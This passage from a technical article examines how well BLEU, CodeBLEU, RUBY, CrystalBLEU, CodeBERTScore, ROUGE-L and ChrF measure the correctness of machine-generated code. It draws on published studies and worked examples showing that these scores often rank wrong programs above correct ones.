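| Unchanged buggy code | 78.06 | 0 | 90.91 | 0 |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0 | 72.08 | 2.5 |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7 | 89.25 | 3.7 |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4 | 91.07 | 5.2 |

On the shorter functions, the unchanged code gets a higher BLEU score than the output of any of the three models. CodeBERT, which had already been trained on a large amount of code, reproduced the programmer's fix for about one function in six, but it scored 0.64 points below the unchanged code. On the longer functions, it scored 0.16 points above the unchanged code. The unchanged code scores higher on longer functions because a fix usually leaves a larger share of a long function untouched, which is also why a function with a one-token bug scores higher when it is longer.

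Two features of the dataset affect these figures. Its creators replaced the original variable and method names with standard ones, which may have made the texts more alike. They also identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "bug" in the programmers' notes, so a few of the "buggy" functions may have worked. Neither changes the main result, because a method that never tries to fix a bug should not rank first in a test of bug fixing.

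*CodeXGLUE* used exact match as its main score for this task. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) did the same, partly because simply copying the buggy code earns a high BLEU score. Exact match rejects some correct repairs, as the previous section explained, but it gives no credit for leaving the bug in place.

The BLEU score of unchanged code varies widely between tasks. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) tested models that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment. The unchanged code scored 58.75, while the paper's own model, CodeReviewer, scored 82.61 and matched the programmer's revision exactly in 30% of cases. T5, a general language model, scored 77.03, which is 18 points above the unchanged code. CodeBERT had almost the same score on the short repairs, but there it was slightly below the unchanged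 code. When *CodeXGLUE* tested translation from Java to C#, the unchanged Java code scored only 18.54.

A BLEU score for revised code therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of the unchanged code. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) recommends this baseline but reports that none of the articles it surveyed included it. Most models in those articles had BLEU scores between 70 and 80, and the survey could conclude only that their results were fairly consistent.

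### Passing and failing programs from Codex

Finding out how often these problems matter requires comparing the scores of working and broken programs from a real model. Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 using answers from Codex-12B, the 12-billion-parameter version of their model, to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks with unit tests. They used 200 samples per task to estimate pass rates. For the BLEU comparison, they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes a model's answers fairly varied.

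"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measures the BLEU score of each generated sample against its task's reference solution. For each of four randomly chosen tasks, the paper plots one curve for the scores of samples that passed the tests and another for the scores of those that failed.

The BLEU curves for passing and failing samples overlapped heavily in all four plots, so no cut-off would separate the two groups. Within the overlap, a sample's BLEU score gives little indication of whether it works. Chen and colleagues also state that programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs equivalent to it. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean more working programs in practice.

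Chen and colleagues' comparison is stronger because it keeps the tasks separate. Typical BLEU scores probably differ from task to task, since some tasks have many possible solutions and others have few. If the researchers had pooled all the samples, those differences could have hidden a relation between BLEU and correctness or created a false one.

Failing samples are classified more reliably than passing ones. A sample that fails a test certainly differs from the reference on some input, as long as the reference is correct, but a sample that passes may still be wrong because HumanEval averages only 7.7 tests per task. Any wrong programs among the passing samples would make the two curves look more alike than they should.

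The plots cover only four of the 164 tasks, and Chen and colleagues give no correlation coefficient or other measure of the overlap with them. The passing samples could still have had a somewhat higher average BLEU. Each curve is a probability density, which has the same total area whether it represents five samples or 150, so the plots don't show how many samples are behind each curve. That number could be very small. Chen and colleagues give three example tasks on which Codex-12B passed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and at the lowest of these rates 200 samples would contain about one working program. All the samples also came from a single model, so the plots can't show how often BLEU would rank two models in the wrong order.

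## CodeBLEU and other attempts to repair the score

BLEU treats a program as a flat sequence of tokens. A comma counts as much as an `if`, and the score doesn't reflect where a variable's value came from. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to add such information to the score without requiring tests.

The best-known attempt to repair BLEU for code is CodeBLEU. Ren and colleagues proposed it in 2020 because BLEU could favour candidates with serious logical errors, and exact match rejected correct candidates that differed from the reference. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation.

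### The four parts of CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores, each given here on a scale of 0 to 100:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword-weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1. Ren and colleagues gave each of the four parts a weight of 0.25 in their main experiment. They later recommended 0.1 for each of the two text scores and 0.4 for each of the two structural scores.

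The BLEU part is the ordinary score, calculated from runs of one to four tokens. Keyword-weighted BLEU uses only single tokens and counts each keyword, a reserved word such as `return`, `for` or `if` in Python, five times as much as any other token. The reasoning is that a language has few keywords and that they matter more than other words. This score is the weighted share of the candidate's tokens that occur in the reference, multiplied by BLEU's brevity penalty.

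The syntax match parses the two programs into abstract syntax trees, in which every construct is a node, and compares the trees. In the even-numbers reference, the comparison `x % 2 == 0` is a node, the operation `x % 2` is a node below it, and `x`, `2` and `0` are leaves. CodeBLEU ignores all the leaves, since a different choice of names shouldn't affect the score. It then calculates the share of the reference's sub-trees (each a node and everything below it) that also occur in the candidate.

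The data-flow match compares where variables get their values. It represents each program as a graph whose nodes are variables, with an edge to each variable from every variable that supplies its value. CodeBLEU renames the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on in order of appearance and ignores their positions in the program. The score is the share of the reference's edges that also occur in the candidate.

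Ren and colleagues show why data flow is needed with a function that calculates the mean of an array. The reference ends in `return y`, but the candidate returns the wrong variable with `return x`. Its BLEU score is 95.47. Its syntax match is 100 because that score excludes leaves, and the two trees differ only in the leaf that holds the variable name. Only the data-flow comparison exposes the error, since the returned value comes from `y` in the reference and `x` in the candidate.

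Two more examples in the same paper show how the parts work together. One candidate has the wrong return type, the wrong type of constant, an undeclared variable and a missing closing brace. The other is correct and differs from its reference only in its local variable names.

| | Broken candidate | Renamed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75.43 | 75.71 |
| Keyword-weighted BLEU | 74.91 | 76.46 |
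| Syntax match | 61.90 | 100 |
| Data-flow match | 66.67 | 100 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 69.73 | 88.04 |

BLEU scores the two candidates almost the same, but CodeBLEU scores the correct one 18 points higher. (A caption in the paper gives the renamed candidate 68.14 for BLEU and 83.97 for CodeBLEU, which would make the CodeBLEU gap 14 points.) The broken candidate matches 13 of the reference's 21 sub-trees and two of its three data-flow edges. The third edge doesn't match because the undeclared variable has no earlier value to connect to.

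CodeBLEU therefore corrects one fault of BLEU. Renaming variables does not affect half of the formula, or 80% of it with the recommended weights. CodeBLEU helps with wrong programs only when the error changes the shape of the syntax tree or the source of a value.

### CodeBLEU on the even-numbers task

The wrong even-numbers candidate differs from the reference in one constant:

```
return sum(x for x in nums if x % 2 == 1)
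```

Its BLEU is 86.7. The keyword-weighted score counts each of the line's four keywords (`return`, `for`, `in` and `if`) as 5 and each of its eleven other tokens as 1, for a total of 31. Only the token `1` fails to match, so the score is 30/31, or 96.8.

The constant is a leaf, so the two syntax trees are identical without it and the syntax match is 100. The data-flow match is also 100 if the evaluator's software extracts the data flow in the same way from both lines, since `x` still takes its values from `nums`. With equal weights, CodeBLEU is:

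0.25 × 86.7 + 0.25 × 96.8 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 95.9

The wrong program scores nine points higher on CodeBLEU than on BLEU. The recommended weights raise its score further, to 98.3, because they emphasize the two components that a changed constant doesn't affect.

The correct candidate, `return sum(filter(lambda n: n % 2 == 0, nums))`, has a BLEU of 22.0. Its keyword-weighted score is 13/25, or 52.0. Most of the loss comes from names, punctuation and the keyword `lambda`, whose mismatch counts as much as five mismatched names. If both structural parts were 100, CodeBLEU with equal weights would be 68.5, which is 27 points below the wrong program's score. The actual score must be lower, because the candidate's tree has a function inside a call where the reference has a loop.

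The sum program from the earlier sections gives similar results. Under the published definitions, both structural parts score 100 in every row of the table.

| Change to the reference | Correct? | BLEU | Keyword-weighted BLEU | CodeBLEU, equal weights | CodeBLEU, recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i <= n` becomes `i < n` | no | 84.9 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| `total += i` becomes `total -= i` | no | 84.9 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
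| `total` becomes `result` | yes | 73.3 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| `total` becomes `s`, and `i` becomes `k` | yes | 0 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 87.4 |

CodeBLEU scores the renamed programs much higher than BLEU does, and the one with two new names rises from 0 to 68.5. But it also raises the scores of the wrong programs, which still rank highest. The parser that Ren and colleagues used stores operators as leaves, and CodeBLEU ignores leaves when it compares trees, so swapping `<` for `<=` or `+=` for `-=` doesn't change the result. The data flow stays the same too, because an operator doesn't change which variables supply a value.

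Function names are also leaves, so a program that calls `max` instead of `min`, or `lock.release()` instead of `lock.acquire()`, has the same tree as the correct one. The data-flow match doesn't detect swapped arguments because it ignores their positions. If a function receives `fn` and `delay` as parameters and calls `setTimeout(delay, fn)` instead of `setTimeout(fn, delay)`, each argument still takes its value from the same parameter, so the data-flow score is 100.

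BLEU divides its matches by the number of n-grams in the candidate, so unneeded code lowers the score. CodeBLEU's two structural parts divide by the counts in the reference, so they have no such penalty for extra code. Inserting a second `total = 0` just before `return total` makes the sum program return 0 for every n, yet all the data-flow edges of the reference are still there.

The data-flow match can also penalise a harmless change. Swapping the first two lines of the sum program also swaps the standard names of `i` and `total`, as it did for BLEU. The edge from `i` to `total` then points in the opposite direction from the one in the reference.

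CodeBLEU also can't fully evaluate unfinished code. *CodeBERTScore* points out that a model may write only the first line of a loop, which can be useful to a programmer but doesn't parse.

### The validation study

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU against human ratings on three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and repairing buggy Java functions. They ran three or four systems on each task and calculated the metrics on 500 test inputs. Ten people who knew Java and C# rated the systems' outputs for 50 of the inputs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

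| Task | System | BLEU | Exact match (%) | CodeBLEU | Judges' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Seq2Seq | 12.02 | 3.05 | 18.04 | 1.888 |
| Text to code | Seq2Action+MAML | 16.82 | 10.50 | 21.71 | 1.990 |
| Text to code | GPT-2 | 21.18 | 17.35 | 24.95 | 2.558 |
| Text to code | CodeGPT | 26.45 | 20.10 | 30.96 | 3.125 |
| Translation | Phrase-based | 44.53 | 13.2 | 45.71 | 3.250 |
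| Translation | Transformer | 54.84 | 31.75 | 61.14 | 3.771 |
| Translation | CodeBERT | 80.18 | 60.2 | 82.74 | 4.036 |
| Translation | Human programmers | 81.14 | 63.5 | 84.75 | 4.252 |
| Repair | LSTM | 90.35 | 3.00 | 80.81 | 1.378 |
| Repair | Transformer | 91.40 | 7.01 | 82.16 | 1.545 |
| Repair | CodeBERT | 92.80 | 17.6 | 83.85 | 2.022 |

They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and the ratings for each task. A coefficient of 1 means that plotting the systems' metric scores against their ratings gives a straight line.

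| | Text to code | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Keyword-weighted BLEU alone | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.985 |
| Syntax match alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data-flow match alone | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |

CodeBLEU has a higher coefficient than BLEU on all three tasks, and Ren and colleagues concluded that it agrees better with programmers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each coefficient is based on only three or four systems. With four systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.950 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With three, it has to exceed 0.997, and on the repair task only exact match does. Differences as small as that between 0.967 and 0.977 can't be distinguished from chance with so few systems.

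The largest reported gain, 0.056 on the repair task, may also be a mistake. The paper reports a correlation of 0.923 between BLEU and the judges' ratings on that task, but the scores and ratings in the first table give 0.98. The same calculation reproduces the other eight coefficients for BLEU, exact match and CodeBLEU to within 0.002. If the scores in the paper are right, BLEU did as well as CodeBLEU on repair.

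For a researcher choosing a model, it matters more that all three metrics ranked the systems in the same order as the judges on every task. The study therefore contains no case in which CodeBLEU would have led to a better choice than BLEU. A harder test would have included two systems that BLEU ranks in the wrong order.

The systems also differed widely in quality, which makes high correlations easy to obtain. On translation, the closest two were CodeBERT and the professional programmers, whose BLEU scores were less than a point apart. The programmers' translations matched the reference exactly in only 63.5% of cases. Their average CodeBLEU was 84.75, about 15 points below full marks, although the metric was meant to recognise equivalent programs. Some of that loss may reflect real mistakes, since the judges rated the translations 4.25 out of 5.

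On the repair task, all three systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93 but ratings between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. Their CodeBLEU scores were lower, between 81 and 84, but would still suggest good results to anyone who hadn't seen the ratings. On text to code, CodeGPT had a higher rating, 3.1, despite a CodeBLEU score of 31. The correlations don't reflect this difference between tasks because Ren and colleagues calculated them separately for each task.

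The paper explains that exact match did best on repair because a small bug usually has one natural fix, and the judges rated the outputs by whether they contained that fix.

On all three tasks, data-flow match alone correlated slightly better with the ratings than the full CodeBLEU did. Weighting the keywords made BLEU's correlation slightly worse on two of the three. Ren and colleagues tried seven sets of weights for CodeBLEU and recommended the best of them, which raised the coefficients to 0.981, 0.975 and 0.980, although another set did better on repair. New systems would have provided a fairer test, because they chose the weights with the same systems and ratings that they used to measure the improvement.

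Ren and colleagues also checked whether the scores were stable. They divided each test set into 20 blocks of 25 outputs and found that the differences in CodeBLEU between neighbouring systems were larger than chance would explain. Repeating the measurement would therefore give a similar difference, but the score could still be measuring something other than correctness.

Most importantly, the study compared CodeBLEU with judges' ratings rather than test results. A judge reading a program can miss an off-by-one error, and may give a good rating to a wrong program that needs little editing. Other researchers have since collected their own ratings, and Evtikhiev and colleagues recommended ChrF, which compares runs of characters, over BLEU and CodeBLEU.

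CodeBLEU is still in use. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) presents a benchmark of programming problems in five languages. The benchmark uses tests to measure whether a program works and CodeBLEU to estimate how close it is to a valid solution, because tests don't measure this for incorrect programs.

This use is more defensible. One character separates the `== 1` candidate from a correct program, so 96 is a reasonable estimate of how little editing it needs. The estimate is safe only alongside a test result, because a reader who saw just the 96 would probably assume the program was correct. It also fails when a wrong program uses a different method from the reference. A `filter` solution with a small bug would score low even though it needs little editing.

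### RUBY

Tran and colleagues had proposed another structural metric, RUBY, in 2019. It compares two programs at one of three levels, from most to least abstract: the program dependence graph, the syntax tree or the plain text. The program dependence graph connects each statement to the statements that supply its values or decide whether it runs. The score depends on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one program's graph, tree or text into the other's, with fewer changes giving a higher score.

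RUBY compares the two programs' dependence graphs if both graphs can be built. If not, it compares their syntax trees, or their text if the candidate doesn't parse.

Dependence graphs can match equivalent code even when the tokens differ. In one of the translations that Tran and colleagues examined, the reference loops over the items in a list directly, while the candidate loops over their positions. The two methods do the same thing and have equivalent dependence graphs, but the BLEU score is only 40. Across three translation systems, RUBY's average correlation with a developer's grades was 0.775, compared with 0.583 for BLEU.

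Machine-written code often lacks the information needed to build the graph. The researchers could build graphs for 239 of the 375 methods translated by their best system, but for only 128 from a neural system and 75 from a phrase-based one. For 252 of the phrase-based system's methods, about two-thirds, they couldn't build a syntax tree either, so RUBY scored those methods on text alone.

Falling back also puts different candidates on different scales. Without its closing bracket, the even-numbers reference doesn't parse, so RUBY compares it as text. It is missing only one token out of 15, so it scores 93.3 even though it can't run. A working program with a somewhat different graph can easily score lower. Newer models write fewer programs with syntax errors, so this problem has probably become rarer since 2019.

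### CrystalBLEU

*CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) takes a simpler approach. It works like BLEU but leaves out the n-grams that even unrelated programs share, such as the opening of a `for` loop or a closing bracket followed by a semicolon. The released code counts every run of one to four tokens in a large collection of programs, then ignores the 500 most frequent when comparing a candidate with its reference.

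CrystalBLEU deals with the boilerplate that inflates BLEU scores in datasets such as Hearthstone. It is still fast and works for any language, even when the code is incomplete. *CrystalBLEU* reports that the metric distinguishes similar from dissimilar programs 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code.

Distinguishability, the measure behind this claim, is the average score for pairs of programs that solve the same problem divided by the average score for pairs that solve different problems. *CodeBERTScore* reports values of 2.36 for BLEU, 5.96 for CrystalBLEU and 1.44 for CodeBLEU on Java programs from a competition website. CodeBLEU therefore did worse than BLEU, the metric it was designed to replace.

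The same paper shows how easily the ratio can mislead. Raising every score to a high power shrinks low scores much faster than high ones. This can increase the ratio for the paper's own metric to 120,000 without changing the ranking of the pairs.

Removing common n-grams doesn't help with the two errors in the even-numbers task either. The `filter` candidate still uses different tokens from the reference. The constants `0` and `1` are so frequent in Python that both may well be among the 500 ignored n-grams, and the wrong constant would then lower the score only through the longer n-grams that contain it.

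In a Java example from *CodeBERTScore*, the reference searches a list for an object and returns its position, or −1 if the object isn't there. One candidate returns only `true` or `false`. Another returns the correct position but counts through the list differently. Both BLEU and CrystalBLEU give the higher score to the first candidate, which copies the reference's loop.

### CodeBERTScore

The metrics so far either ignore a token or give it credit only if the same token occurs in the reference. CodeBERTScore (2023) gives partial credit for tokens that tend to play a similar role. It uses CodeBERT, a neural network trained on a large amount of public code to fill in hidden tokens. For each token, the network produces a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and everything around it.

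The metric passes the task description through the network twice, once with the reference and once with the candidate. It discards the vectors for the description and for all punctuation except arithmetic operators. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every remaining candidate vector and every remaining reference vector. Cosine similarity is highest when two vectors point in the same direction.

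Precision (P) is the average similarity between each candidate token and its best match in the reference. Recall (R) is the average similarity between each reference token and its best match in the candidate. The final score combines the two, either equally, as 2PR/(P + R), or with more weight on recall, as 10PR/(9P + R).

The expressions `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` both calculate a square root, but the only token they share is `x`. CodeBERTScore can match the pieces of `sqrt` with the pieces of `0.5`, which counting n-grams cannot do. In experiments with four programming languages, it agreed with test results somewhat better than BLEU did.

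Similar vectors don't guarantee the same behaviour, though. Another example in *CodeBERTScore* matches `shutil.rmtree(folder)` with `os.rmdir(folder)` because both delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` stops with an error if the folder contains files, whereas `shutil.rmtree` deletes them too, so confusing the two causes a bug. The network learns from public code, where the two calls appear in similar surroundings.

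Under the published rule, the metric treats comparison signs such as `<` and `<=` as punctuation, not arithmetic operators, and discards their vectors. An off-by-one error that swaps them therefore affects the score only through small changes in the vectors of the neighbouring tokens.

The raw scores also occupy a narrow range. On a scale from 0 to 1, random pairs of unrelated programs averaged 0.78 in Java and 0.76 in C++, so a reader could mistake a raw score of 0.8 for a good result. The paper offers a rescaled version that spreads the scores out without changing the ranking.

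### A test with misleading pairs

In 2025, Dristi and Dwyer examined how much these metrics depend on the code's appearance. They chose CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore. CodeScore is a language model trained on the results of running programs to estimate how closely a candidate behaves like its reference.

The first experiment used 1,000 pairs of Python programs, each with a slow and a fast version that do the same thing. It measured how alike each pair looked by averaging the similarity of their text and the similarity of their syntax trees. Since every pair was equivalent, a metric of behaviour should have given them all about the same score. Instead, pairs that looked more alike scored higher. The rank correlation between score and resemblance, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for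 CodeScore.

CodeBLEU's correlation is partly built in, because its score and the measure of resemblance both use syntax trees. But CodeBERTScore doesn't use them, and its correlation was just as high.

The second experiment compared equivalent programs with two kinds of wrong ones. Dristi and Dwyer first paired 100 programs with solutions to other problems, as Eghbali and Pradel had done. They then replaced those solutions with mutants, copies of a program with a small change, such as a deleted arithmetic operator or a loop that never runs. They kept only mutants whose output differed from the original's on every one of about 1,000 inputs. The table gives average scores over ten repetitions, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

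| Metric | Equivalent programs | Solutions to other problems | Wrong mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 49 | 17 | 97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 39 | 5 | 98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 89 | 71 | 99 |
| CodeScore | 59 | 45 | 98 |

All four metrics scored equivalent programs above solutions to other problems, but scored mutants higher still. On average, CodeBLEU gave 97 to programs that were always wrong and 49 to programs that were always right. CrystalBLEU had the best ratio when equivalent programs were compared with solutions to other problems (8.6), but the worst when they were compared with mutants (0.4). Removing common n-grams helps to recognise unrelated programs, but a mutant also shares the original's rare n-grams.

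The easy comparison, between solutions to different problems, is less relevant to evaluating a code model. A model given a task description seldom returns a solution to an unrelated problem. It more often returns an attempt at the right problem, and the evaluator needs to know whether that attempt works.

Dristi and Dwyer also built a larger benchmark called LoCaL, short for "Looks Can Lie". It contains 3,117 pairs of Python programs, based on four existing datasets. In 465 pairs, the second program is a faster version of the first, and GPT-4 wrote most of these faster versions. In the other 2,652, the second program is a mutant. To label each pair, they generated up to 2,000 valid inputs, ran both programs on them, and recorded the share of inputs for which the outputs agreed. On average, the faster versions agreed with the originals on 98.5% of the inputs, and the mutants on 9.3%.

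They compared this share with each metric's score. CodeBLEU was off by an average of 27 points on an existing set of pairs and 80 points on LoCaL. CodeScore was within 8 points on the existing set but off by 75 on LoCaL.

LoCaL is deliberately difficult, and mutants make up 85% of it, so an error of 80 points is weak evidence of how large the error would be in a typical evaluation. Some of the wrong programs that real models write are near-copies of the reference, but others look nothing like it. The comparison also depends on reading CodeBLEU as an estimate of the share of matching outputs, which Ren and colleagues never claimed it was. The reversed ranking in the second experiment doesn't depend on that assumption and is the stronger evidence.

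In an exploratory experiment, Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore on about 2,000 pairs. Its average error on held-out LoCaL pairs was 46 points when none of the training pairs came from LoCaL and 7 when all of them did. Its error on ordinary pairs rose from 44 to 48.

The retrained model may have learned to judge behaviour better or, more simply, to give low scores to close resemblance instead of high ones. Either could produce good results on LoCaL, where programs that look almost the same usually behave differently and programs that look different usually behave the same. Testing the model on correct programs that differ from the reference only in a variable name would show which explanation is right, because a model that had only learned to penalise resemblance would mark them as wrong.

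## How well the scores agree with programmers' judgements

In 2022, TranX and Codex had almost the same BLEU score on CoNaLa, a dataset of mostly one-line Python answers from Stack Overflow. TranX, a small model trained on the dataset, scored 33.14, and OpenAI's much larger Codex scored 33.04. When Evtikhiev and colleagues had programmers grade the same outputs from 0 to 100, TranX averaged 40.10 and Codex 59.85.

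The programmers gave each answer a grade from 0 to 4, which the paper multiplies by 25. A 0 meant that the code was irrelevant, and a 1 meant that it contained something relevant but that writing the solution from scratch would be easier. A 2 meant that the code was useful but needed significant changes, a 3 that it needed slight changes, and a 4 that it solved the problem. On the original 0 to 4 scale, TranX averaged 1.6 and Codex 2.4.

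The study covered five models: an early baseline, Codex and three versions of TranX. The second version of TranX had extra training on answers collected automatically from Stack Overflow, and the third also reranked its candidate answers before choosing one.

| | Baseline | TranX | TranX, extra training | TranX, reranked | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 12.37 | 28.58 | 31.48 | 33.14 | 33.04 |
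| CodeBLEU | 30.97 | 33.02 | 34.07 | 34.33 | 46.58 |
| RUBY | 43.32 | 43.52 | 44.81 | 46.26 | 57.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.51 | 49.22 | 51.47 | 52.83 | 56.52 |
| ChrF | 17.51 | 28.30 | 31.14 | 32.67 | 42.84 |
| Programmers' grades | 8.74 | 26.69 | 35.22 | 40.10 | 59.85 |

CodeBLEU correctly scored Codex above the three versions of TranX but showed no significant difference between those versions, although programmers graded the best 13 points higher than the worst. RUBY, which compares program structure where it can, put the baseline level with the first TranX model, although the programmers' grades for that model were three times as high. One-line answers have little structure for either metric to compare. ROUGE-L and ChrF, two metrics from language processing, ranked all five models in the same order as the programmers did.

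TranX probably did so well on BLEU because it was trained on 2,379 of CoNaLa's own question-and-answer pairs, while Codex was given three examples. TranX therefore had far more opportunity to learn the usual style of the reference solutions, and matching that style raises the BLEU score even when the answer is wrong. Evtikhiev and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Grades for individual translations

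A metric can agree with programmers in two senses. System-level correlation measures whether models with higher average scores also get higher average grades from programmers. Sample-level correlation measures whether individual programs with higher scores also get higher grades. A metric may have a high system-level correlation and a low sample-level one, because errors on individual programs can cancel out in an average.

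In 2019, Tran and colleagues studied agreement on individual translations, using Java methods that developers had ported to C# in nine open-source projects. Three systems translated the same methods: one worked phrase by phrase, one followed the syntax of the program, and one was a neural network. A developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages graded 375 translations from each system. They saw the original Java, the human-written C# and the machine's version, and gave the top grade, 4, only if the translation did the same thing as the human-written code. The lower grades depended on whether the developer would be willing to fix the translation and use it.

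BLEU's rank correlation with these grades was 0.570 for the phrase-based system, 0.523 for the syntax-based one and 0.658 for the neural one, an average of 0.583. Better translations therefore tended to score higher, but the score of a single translation gave little indication of its grade. Among the phrase-based system's translations with a BLEU of about 75, grades ranged from 25 to 100 on a scale of 0 to 100. Tran and colleagues report that the syntax-based system's translations with a perfect grade had BLEU scores anywhere from 50 to 100, though one of their examples has a perfect grade and a BLEU of 40.

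BLEU causes only part of this disagreement. The evaluation sometimes counted `IsSimilar(` as one token in the translation but two in the reference, which lowered the score of correct code. The narrow range of grades probably also reduced the correlations, since the phrase-based and syntax-based systems averaged 88 and 91. The neural system had the lowest average grade, 71, and the highest correlation. One person assigned all 2,250 grades in about 45 hours, or little more than a minute each.

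Still, Tran and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler text comparison. They counted the tokens a programmer would have to add or delete to turn the translation into the reference, and this measure had an average correlation of 0.591. The weakness therefore seems to lie in comparing text, not just in BLEU's formula.

The shuffled translations extend the finding to whole systems. Shuffling lowered the average grade by 26 points, about one step on the five-step scale, without changing the average BLEU. In a paired t-test, which compares the two grades for each method, a gap of more than 4 points would have been significant. The experiment shows that BLEU can miss a large difference between systems, but not how often it does.

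### How often a metric picks the wrong model

Evtikhiev and colleagues measured how often metrics and programmers disagree about which model is better. For CoNaLa, 16 software-engineering researchers graded answers to 472 tasks without knowing which model had written each one. They also graded the reference solutions, which were mixed in with the models' answers. Each model's answer received about 4.5 grades, which an algorithm combined into one.

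For Hearthstone, four people graded programs that Yin and Neubig's 2017 model and a convolutional network generated for 66 cards. The researchers left out Codex because it had evidently seen the dataset in training. It reproduced several of the test classes in a single run, and a text-match metric would have given those copies perfect scores.

Five models make only ten pairs, which is too few to show how large a difference in score a researcher should trust. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore built synthetic models from answers that had already been graded. They made better versions of a model by replacing its worst-graded answers with the best-graded answers to the same tasks, and worse versions by replacing good answers with bad ones. They replaced between 1% and 30% of the answers. This gave them 3,321 pairs of models to compare on CoNaLa and 435 on Hearthstone.

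A difference between two models may depend on which tasks are in the test set. To check for this, the researchers used a paired bootstrap. It draws a new test set at random from the original tasks, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all, and compares the two models on it. They repeated this 1,000 times and considered a difference significant if one model was better with at least 95% confidence. They did this for both the metric scores and the grades.

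Each comparison has three possible results: the first model is better, the second is better, or there is no significant difference. A pair counts as a mismatch when the metric and the grades give different results. In the table, the columns for separated pairs include only pairs whose metric scores differ significantly. The percentages in those columns are calculated from the counts in the paper.

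| Metric | CoNaLa, all pairs (% mismatched) | CoNaLa, separated pairs | Hearthstone, all pairs (% mismatched) | Hearthstone, separated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 17.95 | 8.0 | 45.1 | 22 |
| CodeBLEU | 16.53 | 5.5 | 62.5 | 6 |
| RUBY | 19.21 | 8.2 | 33.6 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 10.69 | 4.7 | 20.9 | 2 |
| ChrF | 8.49 | 4.5 | 28.3 | 10 |

Much of each metric's disagreement rate comes from pairs where the programmers' grades differed significantly but the metric's scores didn't. CodeBLEU's 62.5% on Hearthstone is the extreme case. Its scores showed no significant difference in 356 of the 435 pairs, but the grades differed significantly in about 267 of those. In the other 79 pairs, its scores conflicted with the grades only about five times. BLEU has a lower disagreement rate, but its scores conflicted with the grades in about 60 of the 269 pairs where its scores differed significantly.

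Of these two kinds of error, BLEU's errors on Hearthstone are more likely to mislead, because a researcher who sees a significant difference will probably report it as progress. If the difference isn't significant, the researcher knows that the metric hasn't settled the question.

Evtikhiev and colleagues concluded that a score difference of less than five points on CoNaLa, or less than two on Hearthstone, isn't enough to claim that programmers would prefer one model. BLEU needs a larger difference than these minimums. On CoNaLa, it still disagreed with the programmers in 12% of the pairs it separated by five to ten points, compared with 2.8% for ChrF. BLEU's rate fell below 1% only for differences above ten points. On Hearthstone, it disagreed in 24% of the pairs it separated by two to four points and 27% of those it separated by more, so the study offers no safe threshold for BLEU there.

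Of the two original Hearthstone models, Yin and Neubig's scored significantly higher on BLEU than the convolutional network, 74.52 to 69.20. Programmers' grades for the two were 68.18 and 65.53, a difference that was not significant in a bootstrap test. With only 66 cards and four graders, the test might have missed a small real difference, but the grades don't support a confident claim that either model is better.

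The thousands of pairs provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because every synthetic model on CoNaLa reuses answers from the same five original models, and every one on Hearthstone reuses answers from the same two. If BLEU scores Codex's answers too low, for example, the same error can recur in every pair in which one model contains many of them. The percentages describe these two datasets well but are a poor guide to how often BLEU would mislead someone comparing today's models.

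*Previously on... Automating Code Review* advises using BLEU only to compare models with each other or with a baseline. Given the thresholds, even a comparison between models can be wrong when the scores are a few points apart.

### Why ROUGE-L and ChrF did better

ROUGE-L comes from research on summaries. It finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both programs in the same order, allowing other tokens in between. The precision P is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the candidate, and the recall R is the same length divided by the length of the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

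ChrF, a metric from machine translation, ignores spaces and counts matching runs of one to six characters. Precision (P) is the average share of the candidate's runs that occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the average share of the reference's runs that occur in the candidate. The score is 5PR/(4P + R), which gives recall more weight than precision.

Both metrics give the correct even-numbers candidate from the earlier sections more credit than BLEU does, but neither ranks it above the wrong one:

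| | Wrong candidate (`== 1`) | Correct candidate (`filter`) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.7 | 22.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 93.3 | 50.0 |
| ChrF | 93.3 | 41.9 |

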